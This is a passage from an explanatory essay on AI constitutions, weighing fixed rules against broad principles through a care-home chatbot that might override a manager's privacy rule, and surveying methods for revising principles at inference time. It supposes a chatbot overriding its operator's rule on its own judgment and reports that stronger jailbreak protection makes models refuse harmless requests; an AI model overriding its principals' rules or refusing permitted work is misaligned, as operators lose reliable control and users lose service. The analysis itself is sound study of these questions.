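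Combining rules with broad principles raises the question of which should prevail when they conflict. The manager's rule would stop the chatbot from telling a son that his mother is planning to kill herself, while a broad principle would probably favour telling him. If the rule always prevails, the chatbot stays silent. If the principle can override the rule whenever the chatbot thinks the benefit is large enough, the manager can no longer rely on the rule. She could add an exception for danger to life, but the chatbot would then have to judge whether a skipped tablet, for example, was dangerous enough.

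Developers can now correct a constitution without always retraining the model. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model its principles along with the request. The model drafts an answer, evaluates it against the principles, criticises it and revises it. This improved compliance even with principles quite unlike those emphasised in the model's original training. Lowet and Kurzeja can strengthen or weaken the effect of their add-ons while a model is in use, though stronger protection against jailbreaks also makes the model less willing to answer harmless requests.

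Such methods make it easy to add a duty once somebody notices it is missing, but they also make it easy to remove one. *The Specification Trap* warns that a fixed text can become outdated as models take on new work. For example, a principle about harmless answers, written for a chatbot, gives little guidance to a model that can delete files. *Living constitutions* proposes that people keep revising a constitution together, but it also warns that a constitution loses its function if it changes too easily, and it asks who should have custody of the text. If the manager could switch off the privacy rule whenever a relative complained, the residents would have little reason to trust the chatbot with a secret.
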